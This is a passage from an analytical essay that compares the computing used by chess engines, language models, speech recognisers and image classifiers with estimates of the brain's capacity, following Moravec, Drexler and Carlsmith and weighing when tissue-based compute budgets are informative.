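We can now repeat Moravec's division with a better program than Deep Blue. In the equation T = B × s × e, T falls from 3.2 × 10^12 instructions a second to 4 × 10^7:

s × e = (4 × 10^7) / 10^14 = 4 × 10^-7, or 1 in 2.5 million.

| Program that plays about as well as Kasparov did in 1997 | Instructions a second | s × e, if the brain is worth 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
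| Deep Blue, 1997 | 3.2 × 10^12 | 1 in 30 |
| Stockfish 17.1 at 600 megahertz, which is probably much stronger | 6 × 10^8 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Stockfish 17.1 with a fifteenth of the time | 4 × 10^7 | 1 in 2.5 million |

Every row refers to the same brain, Kasparov's in 1997. The fraction fell 80,000-fold because programmers wrote better software, so it can't be a property of his brain. Moravec's figure of one thirtieth mostly measured how much computing Deep Blue's designers used.

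The new fraction fits other estimates of the brain's computing just as easily. The measured size of the retina gives 4 to 7 million MIPS for the brain, which makes s × e between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 175,000. Moravec's lowest estimate, 10^12 instructions per second (1 million MIPS), makes s × e 1 in 25,000, so chess is no longer a reason to think that estimate is too low.

So chess no longer supports the estimate of 10^14 operations a second over the others, but it does support Moravec's evolutionary argument that abstract games need little computing. If Kasparov's brain did 10^14 operations a second and he used a tenth of it for chess, e is 4 in a million, which means the tissue he used did 250,000 operations for every one that Stockfish needs. A lower figure for the brain would raise e, but even the lowest in the earlier tables would not make it large unless Kasparov used only a tiny part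 of his brain.

### Language models at chess

Large language models, which power chatbots, learn to predict text and can attempt almost any task described in words. Some can play chess, though nobody designed them for it. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess by continuing the written record of a game. Monroe and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion adjustable numbers. If it writes a move as three pieces of text, each move takes about 5 × 10^11 multiply-adds, not counting the work of reading the game so far. The slowed-down Stockfish plays far better with about a sixtieth as much computing.

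Newer language models aren't necessarily better at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 of them. OpenAI's o3 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but at its "low" setting, which allows less reasoning, it reached a rating of only 758 against chess engines. This rating may underestimate its chess skill, because the models had to request information and choose moves through a conversation, so they also needed to follow instructions. The rating also isn't on the same scale as GPT-3.5's 1755.

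As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* called o3 the best reasoning model at chess because it had won a 2025 exhibition tournament for AI models. Its researchers knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. Models released since o3 may play much better.

OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, so this example assumes a reasoning model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 5,000 tokens before it moves. It would do 5 × 10^14 multiply-adds, about as many operations as Deep Blue did in a three-minute move. A model like o3 might still lose to a club player, even though Deep Blue beat the world champion with about that much computing.

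The model, like a person, computes with machinery that can also translate a letter or correct a program, and little of that machinery is suited to chess. If the model can run other software, it can also use Stockfish to choose its move, as a person with a computer would.

A language model is a useful test of the retina-based method because its owner can count all its operations instead of estimating them from a piece of tissue. Even so, the count doesn't show how much computing chess needs. Stockfish 8 reached 1903 on CCRL's scale by examining 4,300 positions per move, which took about 100 million instructions. A budget based only on the computing used by the reasoning model in the example would be five million times higher, though that model plays much weaker chess.

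## Vision and speech as better cases for the method

Seeing and hearing look more promising than chess for a budget based on brain tissue. Anatomists can point to the parts of the cortex that handle sight and sound, and some neural networks detect features much like those that neurons in the visual areas respond to. We also know roughly how much computing such networks use. Chess is a bad fit because a player uses tissue all over the brain, and the best programs play in a way that has little to do with what that tissue does.

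### Moravec's ladder of vision tasks

Moravec began his 1998 essay with what thirty years of computer vision had shown about speed:

| Computer speed | What a vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow a complex grey patch, as guided missiles did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Keep a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
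| 10,000 MIPS | Find solid objects in clutter |

These are compute budgets for single tasks, and none of them is based on the brain. Moravec turned to the retina only because he had no evidence above 10,000 MIPS. Bigger experiments would have needed more memory than computers had and more time than a research career allows.

The highest level, 10,000 MIPS, already involves some extrapolation. Programs had found objects in clutter in "an hour or so at 10 MIPS", which is about 36 billion instructions. A 10,000-MIPS computer would run those in 3.6 seconds. Analysing ten scenes a second, the pace Moravec gave the retina, would take 360,000 MIPS.

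In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which transcribed continuous English speech from any speaker, using a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry.

If the brain can do 100 million MIPS, as Moravec estimates, and a tenth of that is for seeing, vision gets 10 million MIPS, a thousand times the top rung of the ladder. Perhaps human vision includes much that the programs of 1998 couldn't do. But the brain may also see inefficiently, or the estimate for the brain may be too high, and we can't determine from the ladder which explanation is right.

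### Drexler's comparisons

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, worked in the other direction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He took programs whose computing needs were known, guessed what fraction of the brain does equivalent work, and inferred the whole brain's computing capacity.

He expressed the result as a comparison with a machine that runs at 1 PFLOP/s, or 10^15 FLOP/s. In 2017, Nvidia sold a machine nearly that fast for about $150,000.

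One of his examples is Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that transcribes English and Mandarin about as accurately as people do. Drexler estimates that it needs about 1 GFLOP/s, or 10^9 FLOP/s, to keep up with one speaker. That is a millionth of the machine's speed. On the brain's side, he thinks the relevant hearing and language areas probably make up more than 1 percent of the brain. If transcription takes a tenth of those areas, it takes a thousandth of the brain. So

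machine's capacity / brain's capacity = (1/1,000) / (1/1,000,000) = 1,000.

In other words, the machine could transcribe a million speakers at once, while a brain that did nothing else could manage a thousand.

The same numbers fit the equation T = B × s × e. T is 10^9 FLOP/s, and Drexler's fraction of a thousandth takes the place of s × e. Dividing T by that fraction gives 10^12 FLOP/s for B, the whole brain. The table adds his other cases.

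| Task | Computing needed, per second | Fraction of the brain | Machine compared with brain | Implied brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing one speaker | 10^9 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 times | 10^12 |
| Sorting ten images a second into 1,000 classes | 10^10 | 1/1,000 | 100 times | 10^13 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10^11 | 1/100 | 100 times | 10^13 |
| The retina's work, from Moravec | 10^9 | 1/100,000 | 10 times | 10^14 |

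Drexler thought the ratio in the last row should be over 100, because an average piece of brain is probably less active than a working retina. Using the retina's measured size also raises the ratio. It puts the brain at 4 to 7 million MIPS, which makes the machine 140 to 250 times as powerful as the brain.

Drexler concluded from ratios between 10 and 1,000 that a 1 PFLOP/s machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. He acknowledges the guesswork and invites readers to try their own fractions. For the early stages of vision, he finds it hard to defend any fraction above a tenth or below a thousandth, which still leaves a hundredfold range.

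His best argument is that even loose limits like these are enough for his conclusion. For the brain to equal the machine at speech, transcription would have to take only a millionth of the brain, or 1.5 cubic millimetres, which holds about 60,000 cortical neurons. Someone who thinks the brain is more powerful than the machine would have to accept fractions nearly this small for one task after another.

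The speech ratio is the least secure of the four. If Deep Speech 2 takes ten times as much computing as Drexler says, or transcription takes a tenth as much of the brain as he assumes, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 100. The ratio also covers only the computing needed to run the system, not to train it. Drexler puts training at about 10^19 operations, enough to transcribe speech for some 300 years at 10^9 operations a second. He also leaves the forming of long-term memories out of the brain's side, so the comparison at least excludes learning from both sides.

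A deeper problem with going from one task to the whole brain is that each task gives its own estimate. Drexler treats the brain as a black box and compares only what it and the machine can do, so he doesn't have to argue about how much computing a synapse does. But for chess, this method gives a ridiculously low estimate. Suppose a player uses a tenth of the brain. The slowed-down Stockfish plays at about Kasparov's level with 40 million instructions a second, so dividing by that fraction, as Drexler does, gives 4 × 10^8 instructions a second for the whole brain, less than Moravec allowed for a single retina.

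Chess is a poor measure of the brain's capacity because people are inefficient at it. They may also be somewhat inefficient at transcribing speech, in which case 10^12 is too low for a machine that has to match everything a brain does. The tasks that matter most for such a machine are the ones the brain does best, and Drexler's short list may not include them.

### Carlsmith's image classifier

Carlsmith tried a similar calculation for the visual cortex. In what he calls the functional method, you find a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, see how much computing the program uses, and scale up. The two calculations aren't independent, because the idea came to him through Dario Amodei, the first author of the Deep Speech 2 paper, who had drawn on Drexler.

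The program is EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, it includes the right category about 95 percent of the time. One person who took such a test managed 94.9 percent. The network uses about 10^9 operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so

T = 10^9 operations × 10 pictures a second = 10^10 FLOP/s,

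the same as Drexler's figure for images.

Several adjustments could change this number. Many of the network's multiplications are by zero, and the chip company Cerebras suggests in a paper that 50 to 98 percent of all multiplications are wasted on ordinary hardware. Leaving those out would cut the total to between a half and a fiftieth. But a typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture, while the optic nerve has a million fibres. If the computing grows in proportion to the input, a network with a million inputs would need about seven times as much. People can also tell apart far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, perhaps more than 10,000.

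It is hard to decide how much of the brain such a network replaces, and Carlsmith fairly headed this part of his report "Making up some numbers". The table below shows how much the estimate depends on that choice. It assumes that the visual cortex has a tenth of the brain's computing power, in line with the size Drexler gives it. The last column allows ten times as much computing, in case the network falls short of human vision.

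| Share of the visual cortex's work that the network does | Brain figure at 10^10 FLOP/s | Brain figure at 10^11 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| 10% | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| 1% | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| 0.1% | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| 0.01% | 10^15 | 10^16 |

Carlsmith had separately estimated 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain by counting synapses and neurons. Without the tenfold allowance, the estimate based on the classifier falls within that range if the classifier does between a hundredth and a millionth of the visual cortex's work. He took the visual cortex as only weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

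Carlsmith had good reasons for caution. Kate Storrs, one of the researchers he consulted, told him that human vision does far more than name what is in a picture. For example, it represents the surroundings as a space a person can move through. Even V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, does more than analyse pictures. In mice, its activity depends partly on how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. In a study of 307 neurons in monkey V1, the picture on the screen explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half the neurons.

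It's also unclear whether the network matches people at naming objects. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to be less predictable, older classifiers did 40 to 45 percent worse than on other tests, although a later one got the right answer within five guesses 80 percent of the time. Another experiment compared networks with people who saw pictures for a fifth of a second. The networks were more than 5 percent more accurate on ordinary pictures, but people generally did better on pictures the researchers had altered. Carlsmith found the human advantages more impressive overall.

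If he's right, a fair comparison has to use a more capable program or a smaller share of the cortex, and either change raises the estimate for the brain.

### Using one task to set a budget for another

All of these calculations use T = B × s × e, but they solve it for different unknowns. For chess, Moravec had values for T and B and divided to get s × e. Drexler and Carlsmith start with a measured T, guess s × e, and solve for B. Setting a compute budget means solving for T, which requires knowing B and s × e first.

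Using a B derived from speech to set a budget for speech would be as circular as using Deep Blue's speed to set one for chess. But we can derive B from one task and test how well it predicts another. The table below uses B = 10^13, which Drexler's numbers for images imply. The fractions for speech and translation are also his, while the one-tenth for chess is a guess based on brain scans.

| Task | Fraction of the brain | Predicted budget | What a program needs | Prediction is too high by |
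|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1/100 | 10^11 | 10^11 | nothing |
| Speech | 1/1,000 | 10^10 | 10^9 | 10 times |
| Chess | 1/10 | 10^12 | 4 × 10^7 | 25,000 times |

So the method seems to work far better for language and speech than for chess. If we used Moravec's 10^14 instead, every prediction would be ten times higher, but the one for chess would still be by far the worst.

The result is less impressive because Drexler already knew how much computing the programs used when he chose his fractions, and he could easily have justified making one of them ten times larger or smaller.

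The other reason is that chess would have passed this test in 1997. Deep Blue's speed was only about three times the prediction of 10^12. The prediction failed later, when programmers found better ways to play. The same could happen to speech and vision. The older image classifier ResNet-152 uses ten times as many operations per picture as EfficientNet-B2. Vision may have less room for improvement than chess, since a program has to process every part of the picture, but nobody has proved that 10^10 FLOP/s is near the minimum.

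### When a tissue-based budget is informative

A budget based on tissue is worth having if four conditions hold:

1. The task uses a bounded region of the brain, which does little else.
2. We know what goes into the region and what comes out.
3. The program does similar computation to the region.
4. The program performs about as well as the region does.

The bounded region lets us estimate s. The other conditions keep e within reasonable limits. For instance, if we don't know a region's output, we can't tell whether a program does all of the region's work or a hundredth of it.

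We can only check that a program and the tissue do similar computation and perform comparably when we have the program, and then we can usually measure T directly. The tissue is therefore most useful for a neighbouring task that no program can do yet. Even then, we have to assume that the neighbouring tissue does about as much computing for its size as the original tissue.

The scores below are judgements, and someone could reasonably move several of them by one step.

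| Task | Bounded region | Known input and output | Similar computation | Comparable performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retina's work | Good | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Early vision (V1) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Poor |
| Object recognition | Partial | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Speech recognition | Partial | Good | Unknown | Good |
| Chess | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |

The retina suits the method best because it is a separate sheet of tissue that takes in light and sends out signals through the optic nerve. The weakness of this case is that Moravec's programs do only some of the retina's work. There is no good artificial retina to test against the real one, but the retina specialist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the difficulty is in connecting a device to the optic nerve, not in the computing.

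V1 has clear borders but, as the mice show, it isn't reserved for vision. It's also hard to say when a program has matched V1. We can test whether a person can name a cup, but there's no such test for V1 alone, because the rest of the visual system uses its output in many ways.

When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, V1 and object recognition both looked quite promising as cases where artificial networks and the brain compute in similar ways. Networks trained only to classify photographs had developed detectors for edges and curves, much like those in the visual cortex. One such network explained 51.6 percent of the explainable variation in the firing of monkey V1 neurons, slightly more than a network trained on the neurons' own activity. Researchers had also used a network to design images that made neurons in V4, a later visual area, fire more than natural images did.

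Newer results are stronger in one way. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision networks with brain scans of ten people who had watched over a thousand short video clips. It predicted the activity of each visual region from a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units. For almost all regions, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. On this evidence alone, object recognition would deserve a "good" for similar computation.

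But networks with very different designs and training did about equally well, so Höfling and colleagues added a stricter test. Each visual region resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. A network layer that does what a region does should show the same pattern of resemblances. No network matched the pattern as well as another person's brain did, and the V-JEPA 2 networks, which had the best overall scores on the usual measures, did badly for most regions.

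This is why object recognition gets only a "partial". If networks of different designs and sizes predict brain activity equally well, we can't infer from good prediction how much computing the brain region does. The researchers also cite recent work by Drew Linsley and colleagues, which suggests that vision systems are improving in ways that aren't necessarily brain-like. The best available program may therefore be becoming less like the tissue we'd like to compare it with, which would make it a weaker basis for a compute budget.

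A close match between a program's activity and V1's is poor evidence that the program does V1's job, at least on the measure used in *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026). The paper compares brains with versions of a network trained by different learning rules, and with an untrained version that had random connections. It measures whether pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network. The untrained network matched human V1 best, although it can't recognise anything. In macaque V1, some of the trained versions did better, but the monkeys and the people had seen different kinds of pictures.

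Speech recognition has an obvious input and output, and Drexler's example performs about as well as people. But the brain region is harder to mark off, because transcription depends partly on hearing and partly on knowing the language, and people normally understand speech as they hear it. Drexler's estimate that a tenth of the relevant cortex does the equivalent of transcription is a guess about how to divide tissue that does all of these things together. Without evidence about how similar the computation is, a speech budget based on tissue could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

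Chess scores well on two criteria, and its measure of performance is the best of the five because people and programs can play each other. But we can give it both scores by studying the game, without knowing anything about the brain. Chess scores poorly on the region and the computation, the two criteria that connect a budget to brain tissue.
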